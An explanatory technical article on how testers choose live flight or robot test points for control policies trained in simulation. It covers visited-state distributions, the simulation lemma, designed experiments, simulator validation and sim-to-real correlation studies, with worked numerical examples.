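# Choosing live test points from the states a simulation-trained policy reaches

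## What is a live test point, and which states does a policy reach?

Engineers train the control software of some aircraft, ground vehicles and robots in computer simulation, where a crash does no damage and a computer can repeat the same situation millions of times. Testers then use live runs on a test range to check whether the software works on a real vehicle. A live test point is the starting condition and scenario that testers arrange for one such run before they hand over control. A vehicle could meet far more conditions than any test budget covers, but the trained software takes it into only some of them. Testers need to know which ones if they are to spend the budget well.

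### One aircraft and one missile

In 2025 students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced-projects division, on software that steers a fighter away from an incoming missile. They trained it in simulation and flew it on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. According to Aerospace America, a two-person crew took off manually, chose a scenario and one of several trained agents on a tablet, and pressed "go". The software then flew the jet, performing real manoeuvres in response to a missile warning that Defense One (2026) reported was simulated.

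The *state* is the situation at one instant, described fully enough to predict the result of any action. Here it includes the aircraft's height, speed, attitude and rates of rotation, and the missile's position and velocity. Some of these quantities matter more than others. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (Niu, Zhou and Xiong, 2025) used only the missile's distance and azimuth (its bearing) to switch a simulated F-16 between separately trained behaviours for turning, running away and last-moment dodging.

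An *action* is what the controller commands at that instant. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a trained neural network flies a simulated X-62 by commanding the power lever angle (the throttle), the roll rate and the normal load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of gravity).

A *policy* is the trained function that maps what the system observes to what it does. The press and the engineers usually call it an "agent". The system generally observes less than the full state, because sensors miss things and the designers choose which measurements to feed in.

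Most such policies come from *reinforcement learning*. The policy acts in the simulator, the simulator returns a numerical reward (for surviving, say), and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When training stops, the policy no longer changes, so testers have a fixed policy to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls software in this condition "frozen".

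The *simulator* is a program that repeatedly computes the next state from the current state and an action. A *run* is one execution of the policy, simulated or live, from a starting condition to an end. In the missile flights, a run ended when the aircraft dodged the missile, was hit, or exceeded its safety parameters.

### How often a policy is in each state

A frozen policy reaches some flight conditions much more often than others. Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that the jet mostly did what he expected, such as rolling 180 degrees and pulling, or weaving. Such a policy spends much of its time steeply banked under heavy load, and hardly any in a gentle climb. Once, though, the jet turned left by banking right and pushing, which lifted the crew out of their seats in negative g before the aircraft went into a dive. A fixed test matrix, which is a list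 of test points chosen across the operating conditions before testing, would include those conditions only by chance.

The *visited-state distribution* puts numbers on this. It is how often a given policy is in each state, over a stated set of scenarios. The reinforcement-learning literature usually writes it in the form found in *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021):

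d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s)

The sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and P(s_t = s) is the probability that the run is in state s at step t. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each step count less than the one before it. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes them total 1. For a set of scenarios, d(s) is the average over their starting states. Height and speed vary continuously, so the chance of hitting any exact value is zero, and in practice s stands for a small region of states.

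The discount comes from training, where designers commonly value early reward above late reward. A discount factor of γ corresponds to looking roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) calls the effective horizon. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the discounted visit counts as a slightly "warped" version of the actual counts, with less warping as γ nears 1.

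The warping can be large for a tester. For example, a thirty-second evasion with the state recorded ten times a second has 300 steps. The table shows how much weight each part of the run gets, after rescaling so that the weights of the 300 steps sum to 1.

| Discount γ | First 10 seconds | Middle 10 seconds | Last 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
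| none | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A tester who ranked states by d(s) with γ = 0.99, a typical training value, would nearly ignore the states in the last ten seconds, when the missile arrives.

The undiscounted version is simply the share of time spent in each state:

share(s) = (expected steps in s per run) / (expected steps per run)

To estimate it, testers run the frozen policy in the simulator many times from the stated scenarios, log the state at every step, pool the logs and count how often each state occurs. Long runs add more states to the pool than short ones, so a scenario in which the missile hits early contributes few. If that matters, testers can calculate the shares within each run first and then average over runs. The undiscounted share is the better default for choosing live tests, because γ is a training setting with no counterpart in live flight. Both the discounted and undiscounted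 shares measure only frequency, so a state with a small share may still be the one in which the aircraft is lost.

Training logs can't be used for this count because the policy was still changing during training, and much of the logged behaviour came from versions that nobody will fly. The simulator also changed, as the project's engineers randomised its dynamics from run to run, hoping, as flight test engineer 1st Lt. James Wang put it, that the real dynamics would lie somewhere among the variations.

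### What the distribution depends on

*A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the discounted distribution in a matrix form that shows where it comes from:

d = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹ρ₀

Here ρ₀ lists the probability of starting in each state, I is the identity matrix, and P holds the probability of passing from each state to each other state in one step. The inverse equals the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, with one term for each further step into the run. Each entry of P is the probability that the policy picks a given action times the probability that this action leads to the next state, summed over all actions. The policy determines the first factor, and the physical world, or the simulator standing in for it, determines the second.

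So a new version of the policy means a new distribution of visited states. This is a practical problem because updates can be frequent. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes engineers building and testing updates within hours and sending them to the aircraft in the field. Within days, a list of visited states may describe a policy that the aircraft no longer uses.

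The starting conditions, described by ρ₀, affect which states the policy reaches. In the simulations by Niu and colleagues, the success ratio rose to about 85 percent when the aircraft detected the missile beyond 8,000 metres. A set of scenarios with mostly distant detections will therefore contain many completed escapes, while a set with close ones will contain more runs that go straight into a last-second dodge. The missile also helps determine each next state, so a faster missile, or one with a different guidance law, forces the aircraft into different manoeuvres.

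The last factor is the dynamics, which differ between simulation and flight. *Simulator error* is the difference between what the simulator and the real system do from the same state under the same action. It may be small at each step and still shift the distribution of states substantially. As an invented example, suppose the states fall into two regions, one comfortable and one close to a stall. In the simulator, an aircraft in the comfortable region has a 2 percent chance of moving close to a stall at each step, and an aircraft close to a stall has a 20 percent chance of moving back. The real aircraft's controls respond a little differently, which raises the first chance to 4 percent and leaves the second unchanged. Over a 300-step run that starts in the comfortable region, the same policy spends about 9 percent of its time close to a stall in simulation and about 16 percent in flight.

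The real aircraft may also reach states that never appear in the simulated runs. Before the first flight, testers use the simulated distribution to forecast the live one because they have nothing better yet, even though it comes from the simulator whose accuracy is in doubt. When the missile is virtual, live flights can expose errors in the model of the aircraft but not in the model of the missile, because the missile is still simulated during the flight.

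### What testers set and what follows

A test point begins with a state, so the two are easy to confuse. The crew can set the height, speed and heading at which they hand over, and where the virtual missile comes from, but the policy and the dynamics determine what the aircraft is doing twelve seconds later.

Testers who want live data on a particular state deep inside a run, such as the negative-g push, therefore have to find a starting condition from which the policy reaches it. The policy may not reach it every time, since wind, fuel weight and sensor noise vary between flights. Each test point yields a whole run of states, about 300 in the illustration above. These states are far from independent, so testers can learn a lot about that one dive from them but little about the next scenario.

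### Calibration, validation and accreditation

Live runs are also used to check and correct the simulator. *Calibration* means changing a simulator so that it agrees better with live data. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) describes it as estimating unknown simulator parameters from observations. For an aircraft, these parameters might be a drag coefficient or the delay between a command and the movement of a control surface.

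*Validation* measures how well the simulator represents the real system for a stated use, and it needs data that was not used for calibration. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a flexible model can often fit a dataset even when its underlying structure is wrong. For example, an engineer might tune drag until the simulator matches twenty recorded flights, when the real error is in the control delay. The simulator would then fail to match a new flight with sharper turns.

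Official guidance does not consistently separate validation from calibration. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use, but it also includes using data to refine the model's accuracy, which is close to calibration. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual issued three months later, is stricter and forbids validating a model with data "used to create, fit, or train it". The stricter rule is the one to plan by, and it means that a live run used to tune the simulator cannot also be used to validate the tuned version.

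*Accreditation* is a responsible organisation's official decision that a simulator may be used for a stated purpose. A good statistical fit does not automatically lead to accreditation. The manual ties accreditation to an intended evaluation in a particular region of the operating conditions, so it does not cover everything the simulator can compute. The regions the policy actually reaches therefore directly affect what testers need to have validated.

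### Why live runs are few

A simulated run uses computer time, while a live run needs an aircraft, a crew, airspace on a range, instruments and people to collect the data. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) also lists targets, threats and test teams among the resources a programme must pay for. Some runs are too dangerous to fly whatever the budget, and the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) gives unsafe, infeasible and prohibitively expensive tests as the usual reasons to simulate. Live runs also take time to prepare. In an earlier air-combat programme described in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams worked through software simulation and then hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which real equipment runs against a simulated world, before anyone flew.

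For the missile-evasion project, Lockheed Martin reports billions of simulated missions in training and just over 100 live test points. Aerospace America reports half a dozen flights and at least five agents, so an even split would have given each agent about twenty test points at most. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes a later campaign in which eight flights produced 27 intercepts under AI control.

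A tester should thus expect a few dozen live runs for any one version of a policy, some of which must go to calibration and others to validation. The policy may pass through thousands of distinguishable regions of states in simulation, so the tester has to choose which of them to test live.

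## Why can a fixed test matrix miss the errors that matter?

A fixed test matrix works well for learning how speed, altitude and other conditions affect performance. It works less well for finding the simulator errors that make the prediction for a particular policy inaccurate, because it has no extra test points in the conditions where that policy operates most.

### How designs spread their points

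A designed experiment starts with *factors*, the conditions that testers vary on purpose, such as speed, altitude and the missile's bearing. Testers pick a few values, or *levels*, for each factor. A full factorial design includes every combination of levels, so three factors at five levels each need 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 runs.

Varying the factors together gives more information per run than varying them one at a time. If half the runs are fast and half slow, and each half divides evenly between high and low altitude, every run helps estimate the effects of both speed and altitude. The runs also reveal interactions, such as speed mattering only at low altitude. Testers randomise the order of the runs so that they don't mistake a trend over the day, such as rising wind, for the effect of a factor.

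Few programmes can fly every combination of test conditions. Fractional factorial and optimal designs keep a subset of the runs from which testers can still estimate the effects they care about. The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook gives the example of a laser that diverts heat-seeking missiles from a helicopter. Testing every combination would take 162 runs, while a designed test would take about 34. The smaller test has an 80 percent chance (its *power*) of detecting a real effect for each factor and each pair of factors, assuming the effect is twice the standard deviation between runs. Elsewhere the guidebook considers a 5-metre change in miss distance when shots vary by 10 metres. Relative to the variation between runs, that effect is a quarter the size of the one assumed for the laser test. The number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of this relative size,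 so detecting the smaller effect would take about sixteen times as many runs.

*Space-filling designs* suit simulation, where many runs are practical and results may curve in ways that a few levels per factor would miss. A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible. A Latin hypercube with ten points cuts each factor's range into ten intervals and puts exactly one point in each. Its points can still all fall along a diagonal, so that high speed occurs only with high altitude. The guidebook therefore advises picking a Latin hypercube whose points also lie far apart. Other designs keep their points spread across the remaining factors when one turns out not to matter, or leave out combinations that the vehicle will never fly, such as high speed at low altitude.

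*Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation* (Miller, 2023) compares a factorial design with a space-filling one on a surface that has ridges and several peaks. A linear model fitted to the factorial points misses these features, while a flexible statistical model fitted to the space-filling points recovers them. Miller adds that the flexible model may suggest which regions to target in live tests. A common rule is to use at least ten simulated runs per factor, or 30 for three factors. That many runs is easy in simulation, but it is more than the roughly 20 live points each agent could have had in the missile-evasion flights.

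Miller explains that "space-filling" can mean that regions of equal volume hold roughly the same number of points. This is sensible when nobody knows which regions matter, but testers with a frozen policy and a simulator have some idea, and the simulation lemma is why that knowledge is useful.

### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* relates a simulator's single-step errors to the error in a policy's overall score. In the original version, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved that any policy scores about the same in the simulator and in reality if every transition probability and reward in the simulator is close enough to its real counterpart. This condition is demanding because it covers states the policy never enters and becomes stricter as the number of states and steps grows. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) call a later version the telescoping lemma in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based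 Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. This version weights each error by how often the policy encounters it.

V_live is the total discounted reward that the policy earns on average on the real system, and V_sim is the same total in the simulator. V_sim(s) is the value of V_sim for runs that start in state s. We assume that the same state and action earn the same reward in both, so only the dynamics differ.

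Now imagine hybrid runs that follow the real dynamics for the first j steps and the simulator's dynamics from then on, and call their average total W_j. With j = 0 the whole run takes place in the simulator, so W_0 = V_sim. As j grows, the simulated part starts later and discounting shrinks its contribution towards zero, so W_j approaches V_live. The gap between the two scores is therefore a sum of changes, each of which makes one more step real:

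V_live − V_sim = (W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + (W_3 − W_2) + …

The runs behind W_j and W_(j+1) have the same dynamics up to step j, where the aircraft is in state s_j and the policy takes action a_j. The next transition follows the simulator for W_j and the real dynamics for W_(j+1). After that both continue in the simulator, so the rest of the run is worth V_sim of whichever state comes next. Call the difference g:

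g(s, a) = [average V_sim of the next state under live dynamics] − [average V_sim of the next state under simulated dynamics]

The next state arrives at step j + 1, where rewards carry the discount γ^(j+1). So

W_(j+1) − W_j = γ^(j+1) × [average of g(s_j, a_j) over live runs]

Adding these changes over all j gives γ times a sum in which step j has weight γ^j. Those are the weights of the discounted visited-state distribution without its factor 1 − γ. Dividing by that factor turns the sum into an average over visits:

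V_live − V_sim = γ/(1 − γ) × [average of g(s, a) over the states and actions the policy visits live]

This equality is exact. If the rewards differ too, the gap also includes the average reward difference over the same live visits, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

### How much one error costs

We can check this with the invented aircraft from the previous section, whose chance per step of getting close to a stall was 2 percent in the simulator and 4 percent in flight. The policy earns one point for each comfortable step and none for the others, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If it starts in the comfortable region, V_sim is 91.3 and V_live is 84.0, out of a possible 100.

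In the simulator, a start close to a stall is worth 4.4 points less than a comfortable one, so g in the comfortable region is −0.02 × 4.4 = −0.088. In the other region, g is zero because the dynamics agree. The policy spends 84 percent of its discounted live time in the comfortable region, so the lemma gives 99 × 0.84 × (−0.088), or about −7.3, which matches 84.0 − 91.3.

Suppose instead that an aircraft which leaves the comfortable region is lost for good, and that its chance of leaving is 2 percent per step in flight and zero in the simulator. The transition probability is wrong by the same 2 percentage points, but V_sim is now 100 and V_live is only 33.6, so the gap is 66.4 points instead of 7.3. The effect of an error on the gap depends on how often the policy meets it and how much it changes the outcome.

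In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) use a pair of models like this last one to prove that their upper limit on the gap cannot be improved. The older limit, which also depends only on the largest transition error, allows a gap of 198 points in both examples, even though the scale stops at 100. Such limits help little in choosing tests because they don't distinguish a region the policy crosses in every run from one it never enters.

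The errors can also cancel, because g can be positive or negative. A simulator that overestimates performance in the turn and underestimates it in the dive may still produce the right total. *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing* (McGinnity, 2016) gives a small example of the same problem, with live results of 15, 12, 6 and 9 against simulated results of 9, 15, 12 and 6. The differences add up to zero, although no pair matches. Testers looking for faults should therefore examine g region by region.

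g is also useful because its unit is points of score. Luo and colleagues note that a model may need to be highly accurate at a critical position but can make bigger mistakes where they hardly affect the reward. An altitude error of ten metres is harmless at 8,000 metres but may decide the run near the ground, so ranking errors by metres would rank the two equally.

### Simulated visits or live visits

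Swapping the roles of the simulator and the real system gives the mirror form of the lemma:

V_live − V_sim = γ/(1 − γ) × [average, over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation, of (average V_live of the next state under live dynamics − the same under simulated dynamics)]

Jamieson teaches this form in matrix notation in a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) takes it from *MOPO* (2020), a method for training policies on recorded data, but uses γ where the formula above has γ/(1 − γ). The two agree if the visit weights in the version with γ add up to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1.

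The original form combines simulated values with live visits, and the mirror form combines simulated visits with live values. Before the first flight, testers have no live visits or live values, so they have to plan with simulated visits and simulated values. This approximation gets worse as the simulator's errors grow.

Testers can use the original form with live logs. For each recorded step, they start the simulator in the recorded state, apply the recorded action, and compare V_sim of the state the aircraft reached with the average V_sim of the states the simulator reaches. Chance makes any single comparison noisy, so they average over many steps. This works only if the instruments record the full state and the simulator can start from any state.

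*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has an undiscounted version for runs that end after a fixed number of steps. In this version, the gap is the sum of g over all steps of a run, averaged over live runs, and V_sim depends on the number of steps left as well as on the state. The version covers deterministic dynamics, but the hybrid-run argument also works for random dynamics. Every step counts equally, which supports using the undiscounted share of time to measure how often a policy meets an error.

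### Why training leads a policy into simulator faults

Training partly determines how often a policy encounters a simulator fault. The training algorithm raises V_sim, which equals V_live plus any value the simulator adds by mistake. The reward doesn't separate the two, so training makes an action more likely even if it earns reward only because of a fault. Robots trained in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, learned to slide along walls in this way.

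The effect can occur even when the simulator isn't too generous overall. Suppose ten evasive manoeuvres each succeed in 70 percent of real attempts, and the simulator misjudges each success rate by a random amount, averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Training settles on the manoeuvre with the highest simulated success rate, which will be about 78 percent on average, but in flight that manoeuvre still succeeds 70 percent of the time. The finished policy will therefore repeatedly use the manoeuvre that the simulator overrates most.

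An unfavourable simulator error makes a good manoeuvre look bad, so the policy avoids it. Live runs of that policy will then rarely expose the error, although it may have kept training from finding a better policy.

Lobel and Parr give a limit on how much worse the policy that is best in simulation can do in flight than the policy that would be best there. The first policy scores at least as well as the second in simulation, so if it does worse in flight, its simulated score must be too high, the other's too low, or both. Its shortfall in flight can therefore be no larger than the combined size of the two scoring errors. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) reaches its own limit by the same reasoning.

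Much of the written evidence that training draws policies toward simulator errors concerns simulators learned from recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a model may be wrong outside its data and should not "hallucinate profitable transitions" there. The usual remedy is to train on a reduced reward, r − λu, where u measures the model's uncertainty about a state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *MOPO* does this, with a guarantee that the resulting policy can be as good as any that keeps to states where the uncertainty is small. Luo and colleagues report that alternating between updating the model and updating the policy seemed to dramatically reduce the policy's overfitting to the model.

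The selection argument should also apply to a hand-built flight simulator, despite its differences from these learned models, because the argument requires only a score that contains errors and an algorithm that maximises it. Only live data can show how strong the effect is for a particular aircraft. The missile-evasion engineers randomised the simulator's dynamics during training, which makes a fault less rewarding to exploit if it appears in only some of the variations, but doesn't reduce the reward for exploiting a fault common to all of them, such as an aerodynamic effect that nobody modelled.

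Test planners therefore have reason to expect the simulator to err in a trained policy's favour in the states the policy visits often. A test matrix fixed in advance does not take this into account.

### Twenty-four points placed in two ways

Suppose testers divide the operating conditions into the 125 cells of the full factorial described earlier and can run 24 live points. The simulator is wrong in two of the cells, which account for 12 percent of the policy's visits.

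A matrix of 24 distinct cells has a 35 percent chance of including at least one of the two faulty cells, because it misses both with probability (101/125) × (100/124), or 65 percent. This assumes every pair of cells is equally likely to be the faulty pair, since the testers don't know where the faults are. If the testers instead draw 24 points independently from the visited states, each draw has an 88 percent chance of missing both faulty cells. All 24 miss with probability 0.88^24, or 5 percent, so the chance of at least one hit is 95 percent.

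The order reverses for a fault in a single cell that holds 0.1 percent of visits.

| Where the simulator is wrong | Chance of a hit with 24 distinct cells | Chance of a hit with 24 draws from visited states |
|---|---|---|
| Two cells with 12% of visits | 35% | 95% |
| One cell with 0.1% of visits | 19% | 2% |

The two methods are equally likely to test a cell that receives about 0.9 percent of visits. This is slightly above an equal share of the 125 cells, 0.8 percent, because independent draws sometimes land in the same cell twice. These repeats are useful because three live results that disagree with the simulator in the same direction are harder to dismiss as chance than one. On average, the draws put about three points into the two busy faulty cells, compared with 0.4 for the matrix.

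The calculation assumes that each point tests one cell and reveals any error in it, but a real run crosses many cells. From an unusual starting condition, the policy may well steer the aircraft into its usual states, so a matrix run would also test the cells the policy visits most. The true gap between the methods could therefore be much smaller than 35 versus 95 percent. The visit shares are also uncertain because they come from simulation.

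### What each design is for

Drawing test points from the states a frozen policy visits is a good way to check whether the simulator predicts that policy's score, because it puts the live runs where simulator errors have the most chances to affect the score.

A matrix is better than visited states for learning how performance depends on the conditions, because the policy makes those conditions vary together. An aircraft that dives to gain speed is fast mostly when it is low, so data from such dives can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of altitude. A matrix also covers conditions that the policy rarely reaches. McGinnity lists relying solely on "heart-of-the-envelope" data, from the middle of the operating conditions, as a common pitfall of validation. Testers who chose points only from visited states could make a similar mistake by relying on data from the conditions the policy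 favours.

The matrix has another advantage when the policy may change. Suppose an update raises the share of visits in one cell from 0.1 percent to 12 percent. The points drawn for the old version had a 2 percent chance of testing that cell, while the matrix had a 19 percent chance under either version. Luo and colleagues examine how well error measurements from one policy's visits carry over to another policy. Their limit on the scoring error for the new policy includes a penalty proportional to the difference between the policies. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier on that difference is γ²/(1 − γ)², or about 9,800, before other constants. They concede that this dependence may be too pessimistic for real cases, but the limit gives testers no useful guarantee after more than a slight update. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar result, with one term for the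 model's error and another for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data.

A programme that expects several more updates therefore has good reason to keep a matrix in its live tests, while one testing a final version can take more of its test points from the visited states. Neither approach is likely to catch a fault in a single rare cell, since even the matrix would miss it four times out of five. When dividing the test budget, the programme also has to allow for rare cells where a failure would destroy the aircraft.

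## Does simulated performance predict live performance?

Choosing live tests from simulated visits assumes that the simulator is at least roughly right, and counting simulated runs towards a programme's results assumes more. Robotics researchers usually check such assumptions by running several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then measuring how well the scores agree. Some studies from 2026 report almost perfect agreement. This is encouraging for developers who use a simulator to choose between policies, but much less useful to a tester with one frozen policy, because a correlation across policies requires several of them and can be high despite a large error for any one.

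### Three measures of agreement

Suppose each of n policies has a simulated score x_i and a live score y_i, such as the percentage of runs that succeed. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the points (x_i, y_i) follow a straight line:

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ (x_i − x̄)² × Σ (y_i − ȳ)²]

Each point is a policy, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the policies. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, about 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) named this quantity the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient.

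Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is Pearson's r calculated on the ranks instead of the scores. Without ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between a policy's simulated and live ranks. It reaches 1 whenever the simulator puts the policies in the right order, however wrong the scores are.

Some ordering mistakes cost more than others. Picking the worse of two policies hardly matters if they differ by one point in live runs, and matters a lot if they differ by thirty. Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) takes this into account. It comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 set of simulated scenes for testing robot arms. For each pair of policies, the violation v_ij is the live difference |y_i − y_j| if the simulator orders the pair wrongly, and zero if it orders the pair correctly. Then

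MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j v_ij

This metric is the average, over all the policies, of the worst mistake involving each one. Its best value is zero, and it has the same unit as the live score.

In an invented example, three versions of the missile-evasion software, A, B and C, survive 80, 70 and 40 percent of live runs. The table compares three faulty simulators.

| Simulator's fault | Simulated survival of A, B, C | r | ρ | MMRV |
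|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps A and B | 75, 85, 50 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 6.7 points |
| Swaps B and C | 85, 50, 75 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 points |
| 30 points too low throughout | 50, 40, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B differ by 10 points live, so swapping them gives (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.7. B and C differ by 30, so swapping them gives (0 + 30 + 30)/3 = 20. Spearman's ρ is the same for both swaps. The simulator that is 30 points too low gets a perfect score on all three measures, even though a programme that required 70 percent survival would reject every version based on the simulated results and accept two after live tests.

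### Nine policies in a scanned room

Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether the winner of a simulated navigation contest would also perform best on a real robot. They trained nine policies by reinforcement learning in the Habitat simulator, varying the sensors and the simulator's settings during training. The task was to drive LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, to a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it.

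The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each of the nine policies drove five routes in each layout three times, for a total of 405 live runs. The same number of simulated runs brought the total to 810. The live runs took 40.5 hours of driving under human supervision, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

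The simulated and live conditions matched closely. Each simulated run had the same starting point, heading and goal as its live counterpart, and the simulated robot had LoCoBot's dimensions and its camera's field of view. On the real floor, a laser scanner located the robot to within about 7 centimetres, accurate enough to judge whether it had reached a 20-centimetre target. Kadian and colleagues also found that scan quality mattered, since deleting 5 percent of the triangles in the scanned surfaces lowered the correlation by 23 percent.

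With the settings of the 2019 Habitat contest, simulated and live success had a correlation of only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their live success rates varied widely. The main cause was the sliding mentioned in the previous section. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it and kept going, while the real robot stopped when its bump sensors detected contact. Six of the nine policies had trained without sliding, so at least five of these also scored close to 100 percent when the test simulator allowed it. Part of the inflation in simulated scores therefore came from allowing sliding during the test, rather than from policies learning to exploit it in training.

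The team also used a path-length score, which is zero for a failed run and otherwise compares the shortest route with the distance the robot travelled. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.603. Sliding distorted this score as well, because Habitat measured each slide as a straight line between its two ends, and that line could pass through the wall. Nine of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

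Kadian and colleagues then searched for better settings. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the combination with the highest correlation, which was no sliding and no movement error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path-length score, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five.

### How much of the improvement is real?

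The search and the final score used the same nine policies and live runs, so the correlation of 0.844 measures how well a tuned simulator fits its tuning data and isn't a validation result. Picking the best of many settings can also raise the score by chance. If someone tried 22 unrelated simulators with no predictive value on nine policies, the best would typically reach a correlation of about 0.65.

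The 22 settings in the Habitat study were similar to each other, so luck could have had less effect than that. Switching off sliding also has a physical justification, since the real robot stops at walls, and a team could have made that change without looking at any correlation. Setting movement error to zero is harder to defend because no real robot moves exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues acknowledge that their model of this error may not have matched the error in the laboratory. They could have tuned the settings on two room layouts and scored them on the third, or held back some of the policies for scoring.

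Nine policies are also a small sample. *Fisher's transformation* gives an approximate 95 percent interval for a correlation. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which varies between samples with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.41 for n = 9. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives these intervals:

| Score | Contest settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
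| Success | 0.18 (−0.55 to 0.75) | 0.844 (0.41 to 0.97) |
| Path length | 0.603 (−0.10 to 0.90) | 0.875 (0.50 to 0.97) |

Under the contest settings, the simulator could therefore be anything from moderately misleading to fairly good. Both columns use the same live results, so a live score that is high or low by chance affects both, and the overlap between the columns does not by itself show that the tuning failed. The intervals are probably too narrow, because Fisher's method assumes independent draws from a broad population, and these were nine variants of one network design. The method also does not account for choosing the best of 22 settings.

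### From SIMPLER to the results of 2026

SIMPLER applied the same idea to robot arms, with policies trained on recordings of real robots. Its designers saw differences between simulation and reality in appearance and arm control as the main obstacles, and built their scenes to reduce both. SIMPLER has predicted live performance less well for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on five recent policies that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. SIMPLER's r averages 0.402, against 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.785 for REALM.

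Five policies are too few to rank simulators with confidence, and the paper warns against reading its results as a definitive ranking. SIMPLER's correlation for changes in lighting and image quality, for example, is 0.701, with a Fisher interval from −0.48 to 0.98. The correlations also depend heavily on the test conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the live tests when the testers reworded the instructions (ρ = 1), but its ranking was uncorrelated with the live one when they changed the lighting and image quality (ρ = 0).

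Three other projects from 2026 reported higher figures. They differ in what they compared and in how closely the simulated conditions matched the live ones.

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of r = 0.96 and ρ = 0.98 between simulated and live scores for picking up objects. The simulated runs used a large collection of computer-generated homes, and the live scores came from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test policies on their own robots. The live scoring gave credit for partial success, whereas the simulated task required the robot to lift the object by at least one centimetre. No live run was paired with a simulated run that had the same object in the same place, so the result shows that averages over two different sets of scenes agree. This helps in choosing a generally capable policy, but it can't show whether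 the simulator predicts what happens in a particular kitchen.

Kim and colleagues also found that small changes to the simulated conditions could alter a comparison between policies. An older and a newer policy differed by 14 percent with some wordings of the instruction, but by no more than 1 percent with wordings common in the training data.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares tasks instead of policies. The company trained a single policy further on real demonstrations, then ran it on eight tasks in a real test booth and in a simulated copy of the booth. Engineers reproduced the lights, objects and robot by hand. They also tuned the simulated arm's controller until it closely followed recorded movements, using separate recordings for tuning, for choosing the final settings and for the last check. This is sounder than tuning and scoring on the same data, but it checked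 only how the arm moves, not how objects respond.

The correlation between simulated and live success was 0.96 over five general tasks. Adding three tasks that need precision lowered it to 0.74, with a Fisher interval from 0.07 to 0.95. The report's headline figure of 0.84 also covers all eight tasks but uses a score that gives credit for partial progress. In one precision task, placing glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70 percent of live runs and none of the simulated ones. X Square Robot explains that the simulated robot needed several attempts and that a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, leaving the policy in a state it had not encountered in training.

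Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, matched simulated and live tests most closely. They reconstructed a real workspace from a short video, then ran the same three policies in the reconstruction and on the robot, with the same object positions and success criteria. The correlation between simulated and live success was 0.98 for putting a block into a bowl and 0.99 for putting two pieces of fruit on a plate, and MMRV was zero for both tasks. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below live success, except for one policy on the fruit task, for which they were equal.

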